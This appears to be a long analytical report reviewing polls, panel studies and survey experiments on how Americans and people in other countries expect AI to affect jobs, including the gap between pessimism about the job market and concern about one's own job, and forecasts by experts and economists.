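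CBS News (2026) suggested that younger people may expect fewer job losses because they know AI better. Other surveys give this idea little support, since experience with AI seems to make people slightly more hopeful at most. In Annenberg's survey, 57% of heavy AI users, 59% of light users and 58% of people who had not used AI in the past month viewed its impact on jobs negatively. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 80% of people who had used a chatbot in the previous week expected net job losses, compared with 83% of all adults.

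The type of sample may better explain the CBS result. Roser left volunteer panels out of his comparison and gives an example of what can go wrong with them. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked its random panel the same question. Some members of volunteer panels click through a survey without reading it. If a fifth of the young respondents had picked one of CBS's three answers at random, a true figure of 63% would have come out as 57%. Nobody has shown that this happened in the CBS poll, but a survey of this type is a poor basis for rejecting what the random panels found about young people.

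Other polls found a partisan gap similar to Quinnipiac's. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to expect job losses in Quinnipiac's poll, 18 points in CBS News's and 16 in Annenberg's. The parties are much closer on general concern about AI, at 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in the Pew survey that Roser cites. The gap between men and women is more doubtful. Quinnipiac found women 9 points more likely than men to expect fewer jobs, but in the CBS poll 65% of each did.

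### Other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI and jobs by international standards. Pew put its 20-year question to people in 37 countries, and the results appeared in September 2026 in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026). In the median country, 46% of people expected fewer jobs in their country, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The medians for the other answers were 13% for not much difference, 9% for more jobs and 25% for not sure. The United States ranked third at 71%, behind South Korea and Australia, both at 76%.

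"Fewer jobs" was the most common answer in 34 of the 37 countries. In Nigeria, 27% expected more jobs and 26% fewer, which is effectively a tie. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was the most common answer. Pew had previously asked the question only in the United States, so its survey can't show whether pessimism is also growing elsewhere.

People in richer countries are more likely to expect job losses, perhaps partly because more people in poorer countries have no opinion. TechSpot reports a similar pattern within many middle-income countries, where people with more money and education were more likely to expect fewer jobs, and much of the difference came from others being unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, about 68% in the median country expected fewer jobs, compared with 83% in the United States. Excluding the undecided shrinks the gap from 25 points to 15, so uncertainty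 might explain about two-fifths of it. This is approximate because medians for different answers can come from different countries. Uncertainty can't explain the result in Nigeria, where people with an opinion were about as likely to expect more jobs as fewer.

Another explanation, which TechSpot favours, is that AI mainly threatens white-collar jobs, which are more common in rich countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that a different international poll also found the most pessimism in advanced economies, where worries about white-collar and entry-level jobs are especially acute. The explanation is plausible, but American data offer only mixed support for it. If people judged the job market by the risk to office work, office workers might be the most pessimistic, but white-collar and blue-collar workers gave almost the same answer in Quinnipiac's poll. In 2023, Marken and Nicola found that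 people without a bachelor's degree were more likely than graduates to expect job losses, by 80% to 68%. The 2026 CBS News poll found the reverse, at least among white Americans, with 73% of graduates and 66% of others expecting a decrease in jobs.

This test isn't decisive, because the question was about the whole country. A plumber in a country where many people work in offices may feel secure and still expect many others to lose their jobs. A proper test of the explanation would compare countries of similar wealth but different shares of office work.

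People in some countries may also dislike AI and expect bad things from it in general. That fits the United States and Australia, where about half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. Economics Observatory notes that other English-speaking countries came close behind the United States. But it doesn't fit South Korea. Only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in the same survey, one of the lowest figures, yet a year later they were among the most likely in the world to expect it to reduce the number of jobs.

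## The gap between the job market and one's own job

About 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers are concerned about their own job. Quinnipiac professor Tamilla Triantoro took this to mean that people are more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. That may be partly true, but the two answers don't contradict each other, and the evidence that workers are too confident is weak. By one measure, they expect far more AI job losses than have happened so far.

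### How both answers can be right

The gap is almost the same among people with jobs. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities. Even if this included everyone who was concerned about their own job, about 40% of workers must have expected fewer opportunities without being concerned about their own job.

Suppose everyone correctly believes that AI will eliminate one job in ten. They would all tell a pollster that job opportunities will decrease. If they also knew which jobs would be lost, 10% would expect to lose their own and 90% would not. If nobody knew, each person would face a 10% risk, and nobody would call losing their job likely. Everyone can therefore be pessimistic about the job market while at most 10% expect to lose their own job, without anyone being mistaken.

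The job market can shrink without anyone losing a job. An employer can cut its workforce by a tenth by not replacing people who retire or quit, which hurts the people it would have hired. That may help explain why Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about the job market but not especially worried about its own jobs. People in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey seem to draw the same distinction. The columnist Justin Fox pointed out in January 2026 that they still put their chance of losing their job lower than before the pandemic. But their estimated chance of finding another one was the lowest in the survey's 12-year history.

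Quinnipiac asked about likelihood in one question and concern in the other, but that difference doesn't fully explain the gap. A 2023 poll described in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *A new poll reveals what Americans fear about AI taking their jobs* asked how worried people were about Americans' jobs in general and then about their own, offering the same three answers each time. Four in five were at least somewhat worried about jobs in general, but three in five were "not worried at all" about their own.

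The gap also predates ChatGPT. In autumn 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University surveyed 3,297 adults by mail, 2,871 of whom had a job. Of those workers, 73% said AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, and 23% were very or somewhat worried about losing their own job to it. The 50-point gap compares with about 40 points in Quinnipiac's poll, although the questions differed. In separate Gallup research from the same period, 72% thought they were unlikely to lose their job to new technology within 20 years.

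### How much risk workers see

Estimates of how many people see a risk to their own job vary a great deal, mainly because pollsters ask about different things. Gallup's largest survey asks how likely it is that the respondent's current job will be eliminated within five years because of new technology, automation, robots or AI. In February 2026, 18% of 23,717 employees said this was very or somewhat likely, according to Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. The figure was 15% in 2025, as O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *‘I don’t need help’*, reported for the Associated Press. The 2026 margin of error is only 0.9 points, so if the 2025 sample was about as large, the rise is real. (Another Gallup article gives roughly 19% for early 2026. The difference is too small to matter.)

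The new high of 27% that Saad reported comes from a much smaller Gallup poll in August 2026, which asked workers whether they worried that technology could make their job obsolete. The telephone poll reached only 507 employed adults, so the margin of error for the 7-point rise since 2025 is about as large as the rise itself. But the results are close to Quinnipiac's. Gallup's figure was 22% in 2023, 20% in 2025 and 27% in 2026, and Quinnipiac's was 24%, 21% and 30%. Either small sample could have shown a rise by chance, but it is less likely that both did.

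The lowest figure comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which added questions to the New York Fed's monthly online survey of about 1,300 heads of household. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that just over 10% of workers in December 2025 agreed that they were worried about losing their job due to AI, up from 5% a year earlier. Workers counted as worried if they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. People with mild concerns probably chose 2 or 3, so the result is more comparable to Quinnipiac's 10% who were "very concerned" than to its 30%.

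The highest figure in the table below comes from a question about households. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in June 2026, 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, 37% did not, and 10% were unsure or didn't answer (The American Bazaar, *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows*, 2026). Including other household members' jobs raises the figure a lot. If 30% of workers are worried, at least one worker is worried in 51% of two-worker households, assuming the two workers' worries are unrelated. But many households have fewer than two workers, so people probably also worry more readily about a partner's or child's job than about their own.

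Party differences also suggest that people answer a question about their household partly from their general view of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were worried about their household, a gap almost as large as the one on Quinnipiac's job-market question and much larger than the one on workers' own jobs.

Two other surveys asked people for the percentage chance that they would lose their job. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked workers about this happening because of generative AI within two years, and the average answer in March 2026 was 20%. *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), an article in The Economist, reported an average of 22% for losing one's job within five years, higher than during the financial crisis of 2007–09. The article doesn't name the survey,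 but the University of Michigan's consumer survey asks about the same risk.

| Source | Date | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Fed | Dec 2025 | Worry about losing own job due to AI | 10% of workers |
| Kemp | Feb 2026 | Own job likely to be eliminated within five years by technology or AI | 18% of employees |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Mar 2026 | Concern that AI may make own job obsolete | 30% of workers |
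| O'Brien and Sanders, on a Fox News poll | Mar 2026 | Concern that AI could eliminate current job | About 30% of employed voters |
| The American Bazaar | June 2026 | Worry that AI could put self or household member out of work | 53% of adults |
| Saad | Aug 2026 | Worry that technology could make own job obsolete | 27% of workers |
| Hartley and colleagues | Mar 2026 | Chance of losing job to generative AI within two years | Average of 20% |
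| *The jobs apocalypse* | Published May 2026 | Chance of losing job within five years | Average of 22% |

Apart from the household question, the polls found that 10% to 30% of workers were worried or pessimistic. In the June survey, about 70% of registered voters were concerned that AI could replace their jobs, which is far above that range.

### Are workers too confident?

Psychologists call it unrealistic optimism when people, without good reason, rate their own chance of a misfortune lower than that of others like them. The gap in the polls looks like an example but isn't proof, because most people can have a below-average risk. Suppose a fifth of workers face a 40% chance of losing their job to AI and the rest face a 2.5% chance. The average risk is then 10%, and 80% of workers are right to think they are safer than average.

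Workers as a group are too confident if the average of their own estimates is lower than the share who go on to lose their jobs. If 10 out of 100 workers lose their jobs, the estimates of all 100 should average 10%. Most polls can't test this because they don't collect numerical estimates, so the average has to be guessed. In Gallup's February survey, if the 18% who thought their jobs were likely to be eliminated meant a 60% chance on average, and everyone else meant 5%, the overall average would be about 15%. Workers would then be too confident only if AI and other technology eliminated more than 15% of current jobs within five years.

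The two-year estimates set a much higher bar, since by that measure workers are too confident only if more than a fifth of them, or over 30 million people, lose their jobs to generative AI by early 2028. Little evidence so far suggests losses on that scale. In a survey of 1,250 employed adults, only about 3% had lost a job to AI, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), though such a survey misses anyone who lost a job and is still out of work. Hartley and colleagues also found no statistically significant rise in layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI. But their data end in 2025, and they say they can't tell whether workers are correctly predicting losses still to come or misreading their own experience with the technology.

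The 20% average also describes the typical worker poorly. Among those who didn't use AI at work, the average was 18%, yet 53% put their risk below 5%. The other 47% must therefore have averaged at least 33%. Some were no doubt very worried, but others may have answered 50% because they had no idea.

People's estimates are also inconsistent across time periods. The New York Fed asks workers for the chance that they will lose their job within 12 months for any reason, and the average was 14.6% in April 2026, according to YCharts' *US Job Separation Expectations*. If that risk were the same for everyone and stayed constant, about 55% would lose a job at least once in five years. The real figure would be lower because some people lose jobs repeatedly, but the 22% for any cause within five years still looks too low. The 20% for AI alone within two years looks too high beside that 22%. Different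 samples explain some of this, but people evidently don't calculate these chances carefully, so an average of 20% doesn't mean that workers expect AI to replace a fifth of them.

Changes within one series are more informative. The 12-month estimate in April was close to its long-run average of 14.2% and slightly lower than a year earlier, but the five-year estimate was higher than during the financial crisis. Workers seem to feel about as safe as usual for now but to expect trouble later.

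Workers predict job loss in the near future reasonably well. In 2024, they put their chance of losing their job within a year at 13% on average, slightly below the actual rate of 16%, according to figures that Hartley and colleagues took from two government surveys. Their five-year predictions have been less accurate. Fox found that the University of Michigan's five-year series has usually peaked around the time employment hit bottom. In those cases people seem to have been describing the recession they had just lived through. The recent rise came after several good years for workers, so it must reflect expectations about the future, but that doesn't make it more accurate.

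### Do workers know their own jobs best?

The Center for Growth and Opportunity, at Utah State University, suggested that workers may be calm about their own jobs because they know them in detail, while other people's jobs look simpler from outside. Long-haul trucking, for example, seemed an obvious job to automate, but developers of driverless trucks kept finding situations that needed a person. On this view, people are right about their own jobs and too pessimistic about everyone else's. The center also offered the opposite explanation, that workers underestimate what AI can do.

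Pessimism fades only a little when people are asked about their own industry, which suggests that it doesn't come mainly from not knowing other people's work. In the Boston Fed's survey, 60% of workers expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry, while 10% were worried about their own job. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the figures were 65% and 3%. In education, they were 30% and 2%. Many of these people must know their industry well, and they still expect cuts that will fall on somebody else. They could all be right if the cuts are small, but not if AI eliminated, say, a third of the jobs in trade, manufacturing and transportation.

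There is some evidence that workers judge their own risk sensibly. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21% on average, compared with 16% in less exposed ones. The difference is small but in the right direction. Exposure also isn't the same as risk, since a worker whose tasks take half as long may become more valuable to an employer.

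Workers' worries have also shifted as the technology changed. In 2017, blue-collar workers were more worried than white-collar workers (26% compared with 19%), and people without a bachelor's degree were nearly twice as worried as graduates (28% compared with 15%). Respondents who expected net job losses mostly thought that construction and manufacturing would be hit early, and only 9% named law and public policy. By Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, after chatbots that could write and analyse text had appeared, white-collar workers were the more worried group, and graduates and non-graduates were equally concerned, at 30%. Workers in 2017 knew their own tasks well, but many misjudged which tasks AI would learn first.

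People who use AI at work estimated the risk to their own jobs at 25%, compared with 18% for non-users. Since users know both their tasks and the technology, this is evidence against the idea that non-users are calm because they understand their jobs. Among users with the same broad occupational group, age, education and other traits, ten more hours of AI use a week was associated with a risk estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. Nearly half of the less fearful users had AI help with writing, compared with a third of the more fearful ones, who were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics or designing technology. Hartley and colleagues infer that people become afraid when they watch AI do the core of their job.

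Non-users may therefore be calm partly because they are unfamiliar with AI. But users could also be overreacting to impressive demonstrations, or their employers could be giving them other reasons to worry.

### What Gallup found by following the same workers

Most polls interview new people each time, so they can't show what else changed in the lives of those who became afraid. Gallup instead ran a panel study, questioning the same employed adults in four waves between 2023 and early 2026. Makridis describes the results in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*.

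In most waves, only 3% to 4% of workers thought it very likely that new technology, automation or AI would eliminate their job within five years. People who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to think so as less frequent users, and the difference peaked at 6.7 points in 2024. Workers in occupations with high exposure were also more afraid than others, and that gap began to widen in early 2026. But workers with similar exposure often gave different answers.

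The Boston Fed's results suggest that, for job worries, the benefit people get from AI may matter more than how often they use it. Among workers who had some contact with AI, those who strongly agreed that it had made them more productive had an estimated 6% chance of being worried about their job. Those who strongly disagreed also had a 6% chance, and most of them had not handed any tasks to AI. People who neither agreed nor disagreed were the most likely to be worried, at 21%. Many of them had given some tasks to AI but had seen little benefit. Only 6% of the workers in that analysis strongly agreed, so the estimate for them is uncertain.

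Employers may also contribute to workers' fear of losing their jobs. Kemp found that 23% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI thought their job was likely to be eliminated, which implies about 15% among everyone else. Staff in the adopting organisations were also more likely to report that their employer was letting people go (23% against 16%), although they were more likely to report hiring too. Some frequent AI users may be afraid because their colleagues are being laid off, regardless of their opinion of the software.

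In Gallup's panel, workers who strongly agreed that they were respected at work, or that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, were six to seven points less likely to fear losing their job to technology. The difference was concentrated among frequent AI users and was small among people who rarely used AI. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points weaker among workers who strongly agreed that they were respected than among other workers, and 11.1 points weaker among those who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about them.

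The study then compared the same workers at times when they did and didn't think their job was at least somewhat likely to be eliminated. When they did, their engagement with their work was 0.20 standard deviations lower, which is like falling from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile. Their job satisfaction was 0.19 standard deviations lower, their burnout was 0.18 higher, and they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job.

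Comparing people with themselves over time removes an important source of error. Anxious people may be both more afraid of AI and less happy at work, which an ordinary poll would show as a link between fear and unhappiness. In a panel study, anxiety that is the same in 2023 and 2026 can't create this link, because the analysis uses only changes. Neither can any other trait that stays constant, such as general optimism or a long-standing occupation.

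The method can't remove the effects of other things that change at the same time as fear. If a company loses a big customer, its staff may begin to fear for their jobs and also enjoy their work less, without one causing the other. Losing interest in work can also cause the fear, since someone who has lost interest may reasonably expect to be among the first laid off. Money troubles could also contribute to both. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* found that workers worried about AI were about 8 points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings the following year. People who fear a layoff would normally try to save more, so some of the worried workers may already have been short of money.

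The same problem affects the finding about managers, which Makridis presents as a way to reduce fear. An employer that treats people well may also have no plans to replace them, in which case its staff are less afraid because their jobs are safer. To find out whether better management itself reassures people, Gallup would need an experiment, such as training a random half of a company's managers and then comparing their teams with the others.

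Even if the whole effect were causal, moving every frequent AI user from a lower rating for respect to the highest would reduce the share of workers who thought their job was likely to be eliminated by only about 2 points, from 19%. Makridis calls 6.8 points a large share of that 19%, but the 6.8 points apply only to frequent AI users, who were 28% of employees in Gallup's February survey.

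## Experiments on how people respond to news of automation

Polls show that Americans became more pessimistic about AI and jobs, but not why. Even Gallup's panel study couldn't separate fear of AI from everything else that changed in workers' lives, which experiments can do. In experiments so far, general news about automation made people more worried about the job market but hardly changed how they saw their own job. Information about their own occupation made them slightly more concerned.

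### Why experiments are needed

For *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023), Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 American workers online in March and April 2022. Among those given no information about automation, workers who saw no chance of losing their job to it within ten years wanted an average income tax rate below 15%. Those who were certain of losing their job wanted a rate of about a third. Fear may have made the second group favour higher taxes, but these workers may have been poorer or further to the left, and so have wanted higher taxes anyway.

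A survey experiment avoids this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different information and then asking them all the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike in income, politics, temperament and even traits that nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than the margin of error, the information is almost certainly the reason. But the method measures only the effect of what people read or watch during the survey, which may differ from the effect of years of news.

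### Concern about one's own job

The most direct test of people's concern about their own jobs comes from Germany. For *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023), Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner surveyed 3,012 employed people online in May and June 2022. Respondents named their occupation and estimated what share of its core tasks machines could do. About two-thirds guessed too low. The researchers then told a random half of the respondents the figure from experts at the research institute of Germany's employment agency, which was 100% for administrative employees, for example, and 0% for social workers.

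Everyone then estimated the share of tasks that machines could do in their own job. People who hadn't seen the figure estimated 27% on average, although the average for their occupations was 52%. Those who had seen it gave estimates 5 points higher. In occupations where machines could do at least half the core tasks, the difference was 13 points. People evidently believed the information but applied only part of it to themselves. This is reasonable, since one person's job can differ from what is typical for the occupation.

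The information increased respondents' concern about their working future by 0.10 standard deviations overall and by 0.16 among workers in the highly automatable occupations. An increase of 0.16 is like moving from the 50th to the 56th percentile of concern. These workers mainly became more worried that technology would replace many of their tasks and that their job would disappear within a few years. Concern barely changed in the less automatable occupations.

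The experts' figures described what technology could do in 2019, and the survey took place months before ChatGPT was released. An updated list would have higher figures for many occupations that involve writing or programming, so it would probably worry different people.

In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) showed 2,977 American adults an article about a food manufacturer that was laying off a fifth of its staff. Some read that machines would replace the workers, while a control group read about the same layoffs with no cause given. Reading about the machines made people more anxious about automation's effect on American jobs, but no more likely to think their own occupation was at risk.

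This may help explain why far more people in polls expect AI to cut jobs than worry about their own. People seem to treat a general warning as news about the economy, and to change their view of their own job only when the evidence is about their own work. If so, media coverage could explain much of the rise from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's job-market question, but the smaller rise in people's concern about their own jobs would need a more personal cause, such as using AI at work. Nobody has tested this explanation on the changes since 2025.

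### Taxes, benefits and unions

Researchers disagree about whether the threat of automation changes people's politics. Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three experiments for a paper called "No Rage Against the Machines", in which participants read about potential job losses from automation. Their opposition to immigration and trade stayed the same in all three studies, and they became no more supportive of retraining programmes, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Zhang reported similar findings in her own summary, Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019).

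Golin and Rauh did find some changes. They asked workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years, and the average answer was about 35%. A random half then saw their own estimate next to the average guess of workers in similar jobs in a 2020 survey, although some were told that this second figure came from a study by economists at Oxford. The second figure was higher than their own estimate for about 55% of this group and lower for nearly all the rest.

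Workers wanted more redistribution when the gap between the figure and their own estimate was larger. A gap of 100 percentage points, the largest possible, increased support for redistribution by 0.22 standard deviations, so a gap of 30 points would increase it by only about 0.07. Almost all of the effect came from people who received bad news. Workers whose figure was at least 50 points above their own estimate wanted an average tax rate 4 points higher than the control group did, and they put their chance of joining or staying in a union 9 points higher. Milder bad news raised workers' stated chance of joining or staying in a union by about 3 points.

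The same workers also wanted a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) about twice as large. This result is less impressive than it sounds because Golin and Rauh measured it on a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to a move from zero to any positive amount. One person in nine switching from wanting no payment to wanting $1,000 a month would have been enough to produce the whole effect. Golin and Rauh also tested 20 outcomes, so one would probably look significant by chance. The union result should therefore be repeated before anyone relies on it.

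The two sets of results are more similar than they look. Since the good and bad news in Golin and Rauh's experiment largely balanced out, the average worker received a figure only 2 points above their own estimate. Simply receiving a figure increased support for redistribution by about 0.06 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant by the usual threshold. If Golin and Rauh had compared only the averages of the two groups, they too might have reported almost no effect.

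The experiments also told people about different kinds of threat and asked about different policies. According to Ladreit, Zhang's information corrected people's views of the threat to American jobs. Golin and Rauh gave each worker a figure for their own occupation, which was enough to increase personal concern in the German experiment. Axios reported Zhang's results mainly for immigration, trade and retraining, while Golin and Rauh found their clearest effects on taxes, cash support and unions. Both studies covered public funding for retraining, but Golin and Rauh found at most weak evidence of a change there. They describe Zhang's policy results as inconclusive, which is more cautious than saying the threat has no effect.

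Fear may affect people's views more than these effects suggest, because people only partly believe what a survey tells them. Golin and Rauh also compared workers by the risk they had named at the start, controlling for the information that half of them then received. Those who had been certain of losing their job scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on support for redistribution than otherwise similar workers who had seen no risk. The effect of the information was about a quarter as large. In Germany, workers moved their estimates about a quarter of the way toward the experts' figure. If the Americans did the same, each point of added fear changed their views about as much as the comparison of worried and unworried workers implies. This calculation is rough because it combines two countries and two different kinds of estimate.

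Ladreit's policy results agree with Zhang's. Learning that machines had caused the layoffs did not increase support for retraining, financial assistance, regulation or taxes on firms, and people became more likely to think the company was justified. But the control group had also read about people losing their jobs, so the comparison only measures whether the cause of the layoffs matters. Nearly three-quarters of the control group already supported retraining and financial assistance, which left little room for an increase.

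Workers who feel threatened may prefer slowing the technology down to being compensated for it. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found that people concerned about technology supported slowing innovation more, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation. *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences* (2022) found that learning how exposed their own jobs were to technology did not change which issue priorities Americans preferred in candidates.

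### Warnings about advanced AI

In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more when they hear that advanced AI will arrive soon. They surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group read no forecast.

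Reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment, but earlier dates didn't raise concern more than later ones, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Nor did the forecasts change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly increased worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) that this date may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

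The result for 2060 could also be partly chance. With about 600 people in each group, a difference between two groups has to be around 5 or 6 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the three dates could have had similar small effects even though only one was significant. A forecast that seemed far-fetched in early 2024 might be easier to believe now, so the experiment is worth repeating.

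Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested political messages in a much larger experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Three randomly assigned groups each read a different version of a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, warned of worse conditions and fewer jobs in the pessimistic one, and did both in the balanced one. The table compares each group with people who read no statement.

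| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement increased demand for political action in general, from 64% to about 71%. Its effect on particular policies was less clear. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, so the cause was probably reading about the subject at all rather than fear of losing work. But support for taxing robots was significantly higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

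None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their job within five years. This repeats Ladreit's main finding with a larger sample, in three countries, and after ChatGPT's release. Zhang's finding that warnings hardly change views on specific policies has also held up fairly well in Ladreit's experiment and the one on AI forecasts.

The results on information about people's own occupation need retesting more urgently, because the German and American experiments both date from 2022. In the closest recent experiment, by Anelli and others in 2025, workers watched videos of a language model doing the core task they performed most often. Battiston and colleagues report that this affected the workers' support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This fits the idea that a personal threat makes people want to restrict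 the technology, but it is harder to reconcile with Golin and Rauh's finding on taxes and benefits.

Most people had heard warnings about automation before these experiments took place. In late 2024, 66% of the participants who read no statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. One more warning may add little to what people already believe, so a small effect doesn't show that earlier warnings had no influence.

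### From intentions to behaviour

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their respondents again and found no remaining differences in policy views. The sample was probably large enough to detect the original 9-point gap between readers of the pessimistic and optimistic statements, but it may have been too small to detect a gap of 2 or 3 points. News about AI appears every week, so its effects may last longer than those of a statement read once.

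People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to what they do. About 43% of Battiston and colleagues' respondents said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but only about 3% of the sample signed the real one linked at the end of the survey. The extra step, or having to sign publicly, may have put some people off.

In the German experiment, workers in highly automatable occupations who saw the experts' figure put their chance of taking a substantial training course within two years 4.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, from a base of 38%. They also put their chance of retraining for another occupation 5.2 points higher and were willing to give up slightly more of their pay while training. Lergetporer and colleagues did not check whether anyone later enrolled.

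Golin and Rauh found no such effect on American workers' plans to retrain or switch occupations, possibly because the Germans learned about tasks, which training can change, while the Americans saw a probability of losing their job altogether. Training is also easier to afford in Germany, where the employment agency can pay up to the full cost of longer courses. But the German workers who saw the figure did not choose less automatable occupations when asked what they would retrain for. They may not have known which occupations those were, since most had misjudged how automatable their own was.

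Degree choice would be a stronger test than a stated intention, because a degree takes years of study and often a lot of money. Fear of AI could plausibly put students off subjects such as computing, but enrolment figures alone couldn't show that it had. Students might instead be reacting to a shortage of entry-level programming jobs, whatever its cause, or moving to degrees in data science or AI that colleges count separately. Others might decide they could learn to program with AI and study something else.

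An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could give a random half of college applicants information about AI and job prospects in different fields, then use enrolment records to compare what the two groups went on to study. Following them for several years would show whether any effect lasted.

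## What economists, AI experts and executives expect

AI experts are much less likely than the public to say that AI will reduce the number of jobs, and most economists say they don't know. But when researchers asked experts and the public for numerical forecasts, their answers were similar, and the public's were slightly more optimistic than the economists'.

### AI experts

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, offers the most direct comparison. Pew asked the public and AI experts, drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences, whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Of the experts, 39% expected fewer jobs, 19% expected more and a third expected not much difference. Among the public, 64% expected fewer and 5% more. The public was more often unsure, but the gap remains among people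 who chose an answer, with 43% of experts and 77% of the public expecting fewer jobs.

The experts were no more optimistic than the public about many occupations. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers and about 60% expected fewer for journalists. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%), and less pessimistic about teachers (31% against 43%). At least a third of the experts must have expected AI to cut cashiers' jobs without expecting fewer jobs overall, presumably because they thought other work would replace the lost jobs.

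These experts make their living from AI, which gives them a reason to view it favorably. The number of jobs also depends both on what AI can do and on how employers and customers respond to it, and the experts know more about the first.

By June 2026 the public's figure had risen to 71%, but the survey that McClain and Park describe didn't include experts, so the gap between the public and experts may have grown or shrunk. A somewhat newer source of expert opinion is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), in which 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields make forecasts every month. Their median forecast was that white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). That growth is slow enough that AI could be preventing some hiring, but it is far from a collapse.

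The panel seems to have been too cautious about AI's technical progress. Its median expert saw a 20% chance that AI would substantially help solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030, and AI had done so by September 2026. Unlikely things do happen, and one miss is weak evidence about the panel's judgement of the job market, but experts who expected slower progress in AI may now expect larger effects on employment.

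### Economists

In May 2026, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panel of about 40 senior economists, nearly all from leading American universities, whether AI would substantially increase unemployment rates in advanced countries over the next ten years. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). The center gave more weight to more confident answers.

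Someone could disagree with that statement and still tell Quinnipiac's interviewers that job opportunities will decrease, because people count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If a 60-year-old clerk loses a job to AI and retires early, there is one fewer job but no increase in unemployment. In comments the Kent Clark Center published with its poll, Erik Hurst of Chicago wrote that labour-displacing technologies have historically reduced workforce participation, not raised unemployment. James Stock of Harvard thought this was the more likely outcome for AI too. The panel was more pessimistic about pay. More than half agreed that AI would hurt the earning potential of many high-skilled workers, and 13% disagreed.

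A panel for the Wall Street Journal answered a question closer to Quinnipiac's, about the net effect of AI on jobs. Five economists expected a net loss, eight no change and two a net gain, according to Bharat Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. Chandar was one of the five, and an economist who feared mass layoffs by 2030 would have given the same answer. But the question didn't make the time horizon clear, so Chandar thought about the next 50 years. He expected fewer people to work mainly because AI would make them rich enough not to need a job.

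Economists lean slightly towards expecting AI to cause job losses over a single year. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, sponsored a survey of 120 economists and labour market experts in July, though fewer answered the AI questions. Of those who did, 52% thought AI would hold employment back at least slightly in the coming year, 35% thought it would add jobs on balance, and 13% expected no effect. Most can't have expected a large effect, because the panel's average forecast was for unemployment to rise only from 4.2% to about 4.4% by the end of 2026. Even that forecast looks too pessimistic so far, as unemployment was 4.0% in November (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*).

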